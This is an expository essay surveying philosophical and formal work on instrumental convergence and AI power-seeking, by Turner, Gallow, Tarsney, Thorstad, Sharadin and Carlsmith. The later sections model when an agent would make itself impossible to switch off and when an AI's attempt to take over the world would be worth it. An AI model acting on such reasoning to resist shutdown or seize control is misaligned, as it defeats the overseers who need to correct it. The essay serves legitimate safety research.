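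Thorstad denies that this is true of intelligent agents that learn their values in reasonably good conditions. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and does not think that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped these values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but does little to make a crime more likely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others. But they think it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage power-seeking.

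Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best reply available. Training can rule out bad values in the situations it covers and still leave many goals possible in other situations. A powerful AI might face choices unlike any in its training, much as most people's upbringing doesn't prepare them for a chance to take over a country.

But the theorem's probability depends on assuming a random choice among the open goals, and Thorstad objects that learning is not random in this way. A child who learns not to rob old ladies will probably not rob old men either, although a goal that allowed it would fit every lesson so far. CoinRun partly supports both sides, because the agent learned the wrong goal, but a simple one closely related to the right one rather than an arbitrary reshuffling of rewards. To estimate how likely a trained AI is to avoid shutdown, one would need to know how its training method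 generalises to new situations, and counting permutations gives no information about that.

### Turner's reassessment

Turner has since argued against a stronger claim that some people draw from this kind of work, that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and not about AI psychology. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI chooses its next action, including its goals, habits of thought and way of searching for plans. Reality determines which plans would work and what they would require, but which plan an AI picks also depends on its psychology.

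Suppose a reckless plan would cure a disease with probability 0.9 and a careful plan with probability 0.7. An AI that cares only about success picks the reckless plan, but one that refuses to consider reckless plans picks the careful one. The theorems on retargetability apply only to some ways of turning goals into plans, so they too rest on assumptions about an AI's psychology.

Turner also distinguishes the claim that most *goals* favour power from the claim that most *plans* for accomplishing some very hard task are dangerous. The claim about plans depends on assumptions about the AI's psychology, because "most" has no meaning until someone specifies how likely the AI is to come up with each plan. Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture, that training an AI very hard for success tends to produce one that chooses dangerous plans.

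In an online exchange with Turner about the first paper, another researcher argued that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. No real system could find the optimal policy for anything like the real world, the researcher said, so that policy might reveal little about systems that people can train. Turner disagreed at the time, arguing that optimal agents were a simplified case worth understanding first, but later called this a serious error that had made the research much less useful.

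Turner also came to think that the first paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent tries to get. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a note that reward changes a network during training, but that the trained network need not pursue reward in new situations. Turner still considers the theorems interesting as results about agents that plan by scoring imagined outcomes with their own utility function.

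## What randomly chosen goals imply about power

The permutation theorems count goals within one kind of model, the Markov decision process. Two philosophers, Gallow and Tarsney, ask more generally what an observer can predict about the choices of an agent if the observer knows it is rational but doesn't know its goals, and so treats them as a random draw. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources or survival. Tarsney finds that such an agent does tend to choose power, in some precise senses of the word.

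### How Gallow samples desires

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a utility function over worlds. A world is a complete history of everything, so it can satisfy the agent's desires even if the agent dies early in it. The observer's uncertainty about the utilities meets three conditions:

- *Equal expectation:* the observer expects the same utility, μ, from every world.
- *Symmetry:* a world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
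- *Independence:* learning the utilities of some worlds tells the observer nothing about the utilities of others.

These conditions are meant to reflect the orthogonality thesis. If an agent's intelligence does not indicate its goals, the observer should not favour some goals over others. Independent draws from a single normal distribution (a bell curve) satisfy all three conditions, and some of the results need that stronger assumption.

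Gallow randomises only the desires, fixing the available acts and the probability of each world under each act, then asks how likely each act is to have the highest expected utility. As before, a bias towards one of *n* acts means a chance above 1/*n* of choosing it.

Worlds also include the agent's own choices, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. The agent can therefore have preferences about its own acts. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may prefer not to interrupt its work to collect humanity's atoms. Gallow thinks a model should not rule out such preferences in advance, which it would do if it let the agent care only about results that several acts might produce.

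### Choices with no later steps

For any available act, infinitely many utility functions make it the uniquely best one. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to every world in which the agent performs the act and 0 to every other world. Gallow does not count this against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what is likely.

An agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. Any utility function can be reflected around μ, so that a world with utility μ + 3 gets μ − 3 instead. This reverses every preference between acts. Because the utilities of worlds are independent and distributed symmetrically around μ, the reflected function is as probable as the original. An agent whose only choice is whether to seize a power station or leave it alone is therefore equally likely to prefer either option.

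Some acts can be more likely than others to be best overall, even when each act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose an agent has three acts. One leads to a known world, and each of the others leads to a coin toss between two worlds. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two draws, which tends to be closer to μ than a single draw. With normally distributed utilities, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. The certain act is also the most likely to be worst.

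Gallow proves a general version of this. With normally distributed utilities, an agent becomes more likely to choose act A as A leaves less to chance, measured by

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where *P*_A(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if the agent performs A. This is 1 for the certain act and about 0.71 for a coin toss.

Each of the *n* acts also has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being best, which is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four. This is because an act beats each rival with probability 1/2, and beating some rivals never makes it less likely to beat the rest.

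A bias towards certainty gives little reason to expect an AI to seek power. Gallow points out that an AI that improved its own mind might leave more to chance, because it cannot foresee what it will choose afterwards. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. The bias may also be tiny. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

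### Keeping options and keeping desires

Choices in several stages produce two more biases. To see one of them, suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If it refuses the first four, it must take the last. If the possible outcomes differ only in which prize the agent takes and when, each of its five plans is equally likely to be best. Four of these plans begin by waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later.

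The bias towards keeping one's desires has a similar source. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can pick whichever it now prefers of "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*", whereas changing them leads only to "change and get *a*". If its present utilities for these three outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, though some decisions favour changing them.

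*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't mean failing to take the required means to any goal the agent has. This seems right about an agent whose goals drift. In Gallow's example, though, the agent evaluates the act of changing its desires beforehand, using the desires it still has. If it expects the change to lead to a world it now likes less, it makes a mistake when it chooses to change.

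Having more choices does not always improve an agent's chance of survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. With at most two rounds and normally distributed utilities, it plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, and more often if more rounds are allowed. It has no general preference for being alive, because it is as likely to prefer a world in which it dies as any other.

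The example depends on the safe option ending the agent's choices. If there were only one round, and the agent could then choose among four outcomes after either staying safe or surviving the game, the safe option would be better about 57 per cent of the time. With a thousand outcomes, it would be better about 87 per cent of the time, because an agent that died would lose the chance to choose a very good one. An agent with many choices ahead would therefore usually have reason to protect its life, even if its desires were random.

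### Whole plans and first steps

After Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, one reader argued that most random desires would lead an agent with a million steps ahead of it to gain technology and resources early, to have more control later. Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply. An early step that opens up more plans is more likely to be chosen because there are more of them, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be chosen. Gallow called which bias would be stronger "a pretty difficult question", but the agent would still be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

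The reader objected that this even-odds result compares individual plans, while instrumental convergence is a prediction about the best plans. Suppose an agent can make a million small changes to the world, or spend one step improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Any particular plan of the first kind is as likely to beat a particular plan of the second kind as to lose to it, but nearly all the best plans might still begin by improving technology.

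The logical point is correct, as the example of the five prizes illustrates. Given any two plans in that example, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet 80 per cent of the best plans begin by waiting.

The reader also proposed removing both competing biases by making the environment fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same after the improvement. Whether technology still has an advantage then depends on how the agent's desires are distributed, as a smaller example shows.

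An agent stands at 0 on a number line and has ten steps. At each step it can move one unit left or right, or stay where it is. At the first step only, it can instead build an engine, which makes each of its nine later moves ten units long. Without the engine, it can finish at any whole number from −10 to 10. With the engine, it can finish at any multiple of ten from −90 to 90.

Suppose the agent's utilities for complete histories are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each plan produces a different history, so every plan is equally likely to be best. A quarter of the plans begin with the engine, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of building it first. The agent has four possible first steps, so a probability of 1/4 shows no bias towards the engine.

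Now suppose the agent only wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. Building the engine is better for 150 of the 181 targets, worse for 18 and no different for 13. The environment is the same as before, but similar final positions now have similar utilities.

Other readers objected to the independence condition because an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips should also like a world with a million and one. One alternative is to draw the utility function from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Independence also gives odd results about chance. If an agent's utilities vary independently with the position of every grain of sand, tipping out a bucket of sand leaves a great deal to chance, so an agent with three or more acts available would be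 less likely to choose it. Hardly anyone who worries about AI has goals like these in mind.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Gallow defended the three conditions as the most natural ones given the orthogonality thesis, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. That request is reasonable, because a defender who prefers smooth goals has to explain what makes two worlds similar, and any explanation makes a substantive assumption about what AIs will care about.

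### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about the distribution of goals. An agent moves through a decision tree with a finite number of possible outcomes, at least three. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how probable a function is. Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's. The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. Tarsney calls an expected utility maximiser with such a utility function a random agent, and assumes that it chooses at random when options tie.

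Utilities do not have to be independent or symmetrically distributed around an average. But utility depends only on the final outcome, and different acts can lead to the same outcome.

Each policy assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. An agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries it can produce, and power is the ability to produce a wide range of them. Tarsney asks how a random agent would choose between two positions when one gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

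The answer depends on how one defines "more power":

| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B if... | A random agent chooses A... |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | more often than B |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | at least as often as B |
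| Permuted interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond a relabelled copy of B's in every direction | more often than B |

Propositions 1 to 4 establish these results in order. When A includes all of B's lotteries, A can never be worse than B, because the agent could still use any of them. At least one of the extra lotteries is also strictly better for some utility function and for all functions close enough to it. The distribution gives those functions a positive probability, so A has the advantage overall.

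With interiority, every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes chooses A. Starting from the best lottery available at B, A allows small shifts of probability in every direction, so the agent can do better by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

A relabelled copy is a set of lotteries in which some outcomes have exchanged places. Suppose B offers outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while A offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns B's lottery into the first of A's, so A has more power by permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 choose B, and those with the opposite preference choose A. A randomly chosen goal is equally likely to favour either, so this kind of power is only weakly convergent.

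Permuted interiority breaks such ties. A random agent is equally likely to prefer B's lotteries or the relabelled copy of them in A. But A's lotteries extend beyond the copy in every direction, so some agents that very slightly prefer B's lotteries to the copy will find something even better in A and choose A. This makes a random agent more likely to choose A than B, although an agent that strongly prefers the outcomes B makes likely will still choose B.

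Gallow's proof of even odds for any two acts is consistent with these results, because Gallow compares single acts or complete plans, whereas Tarsney compares positions from which an agent can still choose among many plans.

Tarsney applies the first two definitions to some familiar candidates for convergent goals. A dead agent can produce only one lottery, and with some idealisation a living agent could produce the same one by doing nothing, so an agent has at least as much power alive as dead. Free information cannot reduce an agent's options, because the agent can act as though it had learnt nothing.

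An agent may even take risks to gain power. Suppose it can accept a position worth 0.6 to it, or try for one worth 0.8 and get an outcome worth 0 if it fails. Trying is better if the chance of failure is below 25 per cent. But Tarsney expects few real choices to satisfy the first two definitions, because nearly every act rules out something that another would have allowed.

### Why no complete ranking exists

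No measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always show which one a random agent is more likely to choose (Proposition 5).

Take three outcomes. In one position, the agent can remove an outcome of its choice, which leaves each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the other position, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the rest. Now consider two agents:

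| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants to avoid the bad one, so it prefers being able to remove an outcome, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes prefers being able to raise an outcome's probability, because it mainly wants a better chance of the good one. A distribution made up almost entirely of either kind of agent can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions, so neither position is more attractive to random agents in general.

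More information about the distribution can determine which change is better more often. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0, the best 1 and the middle one *m*, removing the worst is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and raising the chance of the best is worth (3 + *m*)/5. Removing the worst is therefore better whenever *m* is above 1/3. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens two-thirds of the time.

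Gallow's symmetry condition would also prevent a majority of agents from preferring to raise an outcome. Reflecting a utility function around its average replaces *m* with 1 − *m*, and at least one of the two is above 1/3. So for every agent that would rather raise an outcome, there is an equally probable agent that would rather remove one. Tarsney does not assume this symmetry, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no obvious reason to think the agent is as likely to be easy to please as hard to please.

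### Absolute power

For every expected utility maximiser, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position. Perfect control is unrealistic, but Tarsney shows that small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in the value of having them. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is therefore nearly as attractive.

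How much an agent would risk for such power is a question that Tarsney leaves to future work. A simple case gives some idea. Suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, *m* and 1. It can instead make a bid for absolute power, which succeeds with probability *q* and leaves it with its worst outcome if it fails. Doing nothing is worth (1 + *m*)/3 and the bid is worth *q*. Since *m* lies between 0 and 1:

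- if *q* is above 2/3, every agent makes the bid;
- if *q* is below 1/3, no agent does;
- if *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3, it depends on the agent's goal.

At *q* = 1/2, the agents with *m* below 1/2 make the bid. That is half of all agents if *m* is equally likely to take any value. Agents with better prospects need a higher *q*. For example, an agent that could already get its favourite outcome with probability 0.8 would make the bid only if *q* was above 0.8.

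Tarsney reaches roughly this conclusion about AI. If future systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most of them will find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying. If they live among many rivals, as the most powerful people do today, seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. Convergence is then little help in predicting what they will do. The prediction therefore depends at least as much on the strategic situation as on the number of goals that favour power.

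An agent can also gain power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each go along with any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent has the power to get an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. The theorems do not cover this step from gaining power to disempowering others.

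They also leave out agents that care about their own acts. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing power would decline even absolute power, so no kind of power could be absolutely convergent for such agents. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences should consider attraction to power as likely as aversion to it, so the weaker kinds of convergence might still hold. That is plausible for a random agent, but it would not hold for an AI successfully trained to avoid seizing power.

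### Which distribution over goals counts

Every prediction so far depends on how probable the different goals are. The agent on the number line usually builds an engine if its target could be anywhere from −90 to 90. If its target is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10, building the engine is never better than not building it, and is worse for 18 of the 21 targets. The agent's abilities are the same in both cases, so whether most goals favour better technology depends on which goals are possible.

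*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a probability distribution over goals. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the AI's incentive from premises about persistence. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the AI will do. Even the direction cannot hold for every goal, because an AI whose final goal was that people should always be able to override it would not regard that ability as a disadvantage. Dismissing such goals as unlikely would again require a judgement about which goals are probable.

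In the online discussion, a reader argued to Gallow that the only distribution of goals that isn't arbitrary is the one training produces. The reader compared arguments from "most goals" to a misuse of the no free lunch theorems. According to these theorems, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Learning methods work well anyway because the problems people care about have structure. An AI's goals presumably have structure too, which a count of all possible goals would ignore.

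If the question is what a particular AI will do, this view is right about which probabilities matter:

$$P(\text{seeks power}) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{training})\; P(\text{seeks power} \mid g).$$

A count of possible goals does not directly give the first factor in the sum, but it is still useful if training does not depart too far from it. Suppose that 90 per cent of goals favour seeking power, and that training makes no goal more than twice as likely as it would be if goals were chosen at random. The other goals then have a total probability of at most 20 per cent, which leaves at least 80 per cent for goals that favour seeking power. But if training can make a goal ten times as likely, the exceptions could have all of the probability. Training that turns a random network into a capable assistant makes some behaviour far more than ten times as likely, though it might favour goals that call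 for power just as easily as goals that do not.

In a discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one participant asked why it should matter that an AI's goal will not be a random draw from all possible goals. The participant thought that earlier writers would have been justified in claiming that the vast majority of possible goals for a superintelligence lead to disaster, even if they made only more modest claims about a "wide range" of goals. The stronger claim counters the assumption that a superintelligence would be safe whatever it wanted, but people who expect training to produce one of the safe goals can accept the claim and still think disaster unlikely.

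Neither philosopher argues that real AIs will have random goals. Gallow assumes this only for the sake of argument, and suggests that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the many other things it could want. Tarsney allows that AIs could predictably dislike seeking power, or have values that make their power harmless, but notes that even a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

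Nobody knows what distribution of goals training produces. Tests may fail to reveal it because, as in CoinRun, several goals can fit the same behaviour until the system faces a new situation, such as a real chance of near-absolute power. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair", and calls for careful empirical work on which desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

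## How much an agent would take once limits, costs and other values count

Suppose an AI has one of the goals that more resources would serve. An observer who knows this still can't tell whether the AI will go after them, or how far it will go. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- *Goal realization:* certain things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
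- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence by first claiming that acquiring things like resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (goal realization). He infers from this that many agents would probably pursue them (goal pursuit). Many later definitions include only the first claim. Anyone arguing that AI will disempower humanity must show that AI agents would pursue these things far enough to do so (catastrophic goal pursuit).

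### Costs and scruples

Gallow would find a billion dollars useful for many purposes but does not try to become a billionaire, because the attempt might fail and would take time that Gallow values more than the money. Whether to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what pursuing it would require, the chance of success and the alternatives. Gallow therefore distrusts the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean either that an AI would be better off with more resources or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. The claim about being better off is much easier to establish, but it does not predict what the AI will do.

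Some people have replied to Gallow that resources would cost a superintelligence much less than they cost us. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that costs will be low is guessing at the agent's desires. Gallow's answer is right about some costs but not others. If an AI that calculates digits of π takes an hour to acquire a second computer, it loses an hour of calculation. If it becomes clever enough to do this in a minute, it loses only a minute, and the same would be true if it were making paperclips. But an AI that objects to theft would still object just as much if it could steal faster.

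Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with no chance of getting caught. The money would be useful, and neither effort nor risk explains the refusal. Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and will not abandon them even for a large gain. The step from goal realization (resources would help an agent achieve its goals) to goal pursuit (the agent would try to get them) therefore assumes both that the effort and risk are small enough and that none of the agent's other values forbids the means.

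Predicting that agents will pursue resources to the point of catastrophe requires a further assumption about how far they would go. Most people want a monthly salary, far fewer would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just because they expect to fail. Even an insatiable desire for money would not lead Thorstad to rob a bank.

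### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis depends on what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's thesis therefore holds only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

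The natural definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Sharadin uses an academic called Artie to show why three obvious baselines fail:

- *Doing nothing.* Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only by leaving the application alone. Doing nothing guarantees the job, but it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, so by this definition it does not promote Artie's goal.
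- *Not doing the act.* Suppose an email to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job, and Artie would write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head then makes the job no more likely, although it guarantees it.
- *The probability just beforehand.* Artie will probably publish regularly, and so has a 91 per cent chance of tenure. Publishing sporadically would reduce this to 75 per cent, so it would count against the goal, although never publishing would leave Artie with almost no chance.

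Sharadin's solution is to compare one act with another. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal if

$$P(\text{goal} \mid A) > P(\text{goal} \mid B).$$

This makes some alarming statements harmless. For example, cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal Brett might have better than eating poison, because poison would kill him. But this gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to have to choose between the two.

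Sharadin thinks the same is true of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts of them promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI will rarely have to choose between those two. It would be dangerous for an AI to have a reason to prefer extreme amounts to moderate ones, but many goals give it no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by acquiring a fortune.

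Some philosophers define promoting a goal as making the world match it more closely. By this definition, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, even if it does not make a complete count more likely. Acquiring resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them. A larger bank balance, for example, does not bring the world closer to one in which someone has counted the sand.

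Open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of π, look like exceptions. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals are open-ended. Even if *having* a fortune would serve such a goal better than having a modest sum, *pursuing* a fortune might not, because it is harder and can fail in worse ways.

Comparing acts is the right approach, but Arbital's test for convergence already requires it. Defenders of convergence therefore don't need a general definition of promotion, but they do need to show that the best plan for taking extreme amounts of resources beats the best plan for taking moderate amounts. Sharadin also sets aside how strong an agent's reasons are, although their strength determines what the agent does when they conflict. The claim about the gum is not quite true either, because the price may have risen by ten cents or the first coin may fall down a drain, so a second dollar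 makes success very slightly more likely.

### Minsky's machine and the proof of 2026

Minsky's machine, which takes over the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis, has a bounded goal, because one correct proof would satisfy it completely. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, describes a larger version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process.

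On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

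The work on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis used Anthropic's computers and did not require taking over the Earth. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing power the work used, according to *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis...* (Grey Enlightenment, 2026), a blog post from the day of the release.

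The proof took far fewer resources than Minsky imagined, but it does not test his prediction about what a machine with the goal of proving the hypothesis would do. A mathematician steered the work, a company supplied the computers, and there is no reason to think that the proof was Claude's final goal. Claude also had no opportunity to take over the Earth, so we learn little from the fact that it didn't.

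The task also looked uncertain beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. A machine that did not know how much computing power it needed would have had a reason to get more. Suppose it considered ten answers equally likely, rising in tenfold steps from its present computing power to a billion times as much. Its chance of success would be 10 per cent with what it had, and each tenfold increase would add another 10 percentage points. But if acquiring computers was risky and it would lose little by failing at the proof, it would do better to try with its present computers first, because they might be enough.

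Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees the proof as a warning for a different reason. He expects the methods behind it to make AI good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. This concern is about what AI can do, and it doesn't depend on any AI wanting more computers.

### Resources as insurance

Defenders of convergence can reply that a machine built to maximise the *probability* of a correct proof could always check again, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips. Suppose each independent checking program has a 1 in 100 chance of missing an error. If three programs approve a proof that had an even chance of being wrong, the chance of an error falls to about one in a million, and a fourth reduces it to about one in a hundred million. A maximiser with no better option would therefore keep checking after the point where the mathematicians declared full confidence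 and stopped. Similarly, Arbital's AI whose goal is to keep a button pressed could always add a spare power supply, a thicker wall or a defence against asteroids.

Whether it would add them depends on the risks. Suppose each unit of resource has a 0.9 chance of achieving the goal, independently of the others, and one success is enough. The agent starts with one unit. It can double its stock as often as it likes before it tries, but each doubling carries a 0.01 risk of losing everything, which would make success impossible. After *n* doublings, its probability of success is

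$$0.99^{n}\,\big(1 - 0.1^{2^{n}}\big).$$

| Doublings | Units | Chance of success with the risk | Chance of success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9000 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9801 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9800 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9703 | 0.99999999 |

The agent stops after one doubling because of the risk. Without that risk, every doubling would improve the agent's chances, so it would never have a reason to stop.

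More generally, let *q* be the chance that all the agent's present units fail. Doubling the stock reduces this to *q*², so an agent that faces a risk *r* of losing everything should double only if

$$(1-r)(1-q^2) > 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The agent will therefore accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent for the first doubling, just under 1 per cent for the second, 0.01 per cent for the third and one in a hundred million for the fourth. More resources would always be of some use to the agent, but the benefit soon becomes too small to justify any realistic risk.

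The same 1% risk would never stop a paperclip maximiser whose output is proportional to its stock, because each doubling multiplies its expected output by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. It would continue even though, after 69 doublings, it would more likely than not have lost everything.

The agent with the bounded goal stops early partly because nobody is threatening it. Suppose it already has two units, which give it a 99 per cent chance of success if it is left running, but there is a 5 per cent chance that people will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. Extra units would not help much, because people would switch them all off together. But if the agent can make itself impossible to switch off, at a 1 per cent risk of losing everything, its chance rises to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. An agent whose bounded goal limits how much material it wants can therefore still want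 more control.

### Satisficing and impact penalties

One proposal for making an AI ignore very small gains is to have it satisfice, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. If a 0.95 chance of success is good enough, any number of doublings from one to five is acceptable in the risky version of the example, and any number from one upwards is acceptable without the risk. As in the Bit Universe, a satisficer doesn't need the extra resources but has no reason to avoid taking them. Designers could also require it to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, and it would then stop after one doubling. But it would minimise only what they had counted as resources, and might freely use up things they had forgotten to count.

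Another proposal is to subtract a penalty for the AI's impact on the world. Suppose the agent in the risk-free version loses 0.01 for every unit it holds. One unit is then worth 0.89 to it, two 0.97 and four about 0.96, so it stops at two even though doubling again is safe.

A fixed penalty per unit works less well on an open-ended goal. If each unit makes 100 paperclips, a paperclip maximiser takes everything it can when the penalty is equivalent to 50 paperclips, and nothing when it is equivalent to 150. Only a penalty that grows faster than the stock makes the AI take some resources and then stop. With a penalty of *x*² for *x* units, for example, it maximises 100*x* − *x*² and stops at 50 units.

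Deciding what to penalise is harder. If the penalty applies only to resources the AI owns, the AI can arrange for a company or another AI to hold them. If it applies to every change the AI makes to the world, it will also discourage large benefits, such as a cure for cancer.

### When a takeover attempt is worth it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out what would have to be true for an AI to make a rational choice to try to take over the world. Besides being able to plan, it must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and pay off. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has nothing to gain from a takeover that would last six. If the AI meets these conditions, its choice depends on five factors:

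- *Satisfaction without takeover:* how much it values the best plan that does not involve taking over.
- *Ambition:* how much it values the world it would control if it succeeded.
- *Inhibition:* how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- *The chance of success.*
- *Aversion to failure:* how bad it would find a failed attempt.

A simple formula shows how these might combine. Let *B* be the value of the best harmless plan, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *S* the value of a successful one after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about the means. If *S* is higher than *F*, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success *p* satisfies

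$$p > \frac{B-F}{S-F}.$$

Suppose an AI's only goal is for one paperclip to exist, and it is 99.9 per cent sure that one will. If a failed takeover would mean losing the paperclip, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent, even if success would make the paperclip certain. Now take an AI that values every paperclip equally, and could make 10^20 by running a business or 10^55 by taking over. If failure would leave it with none, it should try at any chance of success above one in 10^35. If an AI dislikes the means of takeover so much that *S* is below *B*, no chance of success is high enough.

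Carlsmith argues that classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily, by many different routes. If success is almost certain, an AI has little reason to worry about failure. If it has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that its inhibitions do not rule out, perhaps because its definition of "killing" does not cover what the plan involves. Even a very slight preference for the world after a takeover would then be enough to motivate one, so an AI whose goal was to make a single paperclip could end up taking over the world.

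Carlsmith thinks that AIs this powerful would be very frightening, but that an AI's decision about whether to take over becomes much more complicated if a takeover is even somewhat difficult. An AI might like to rule a flourishing world but be able to conquer it only by destroying most of it. If it needed help from other AIs, it might have to share control with them. It might also have other goals that a takeover would interfere with. Suppose someone wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants one paperclip to exist. They could make the paperclip's existence more certain by taking over the world, but if that meant a month away from home, they would probably accept slightly less certainty.

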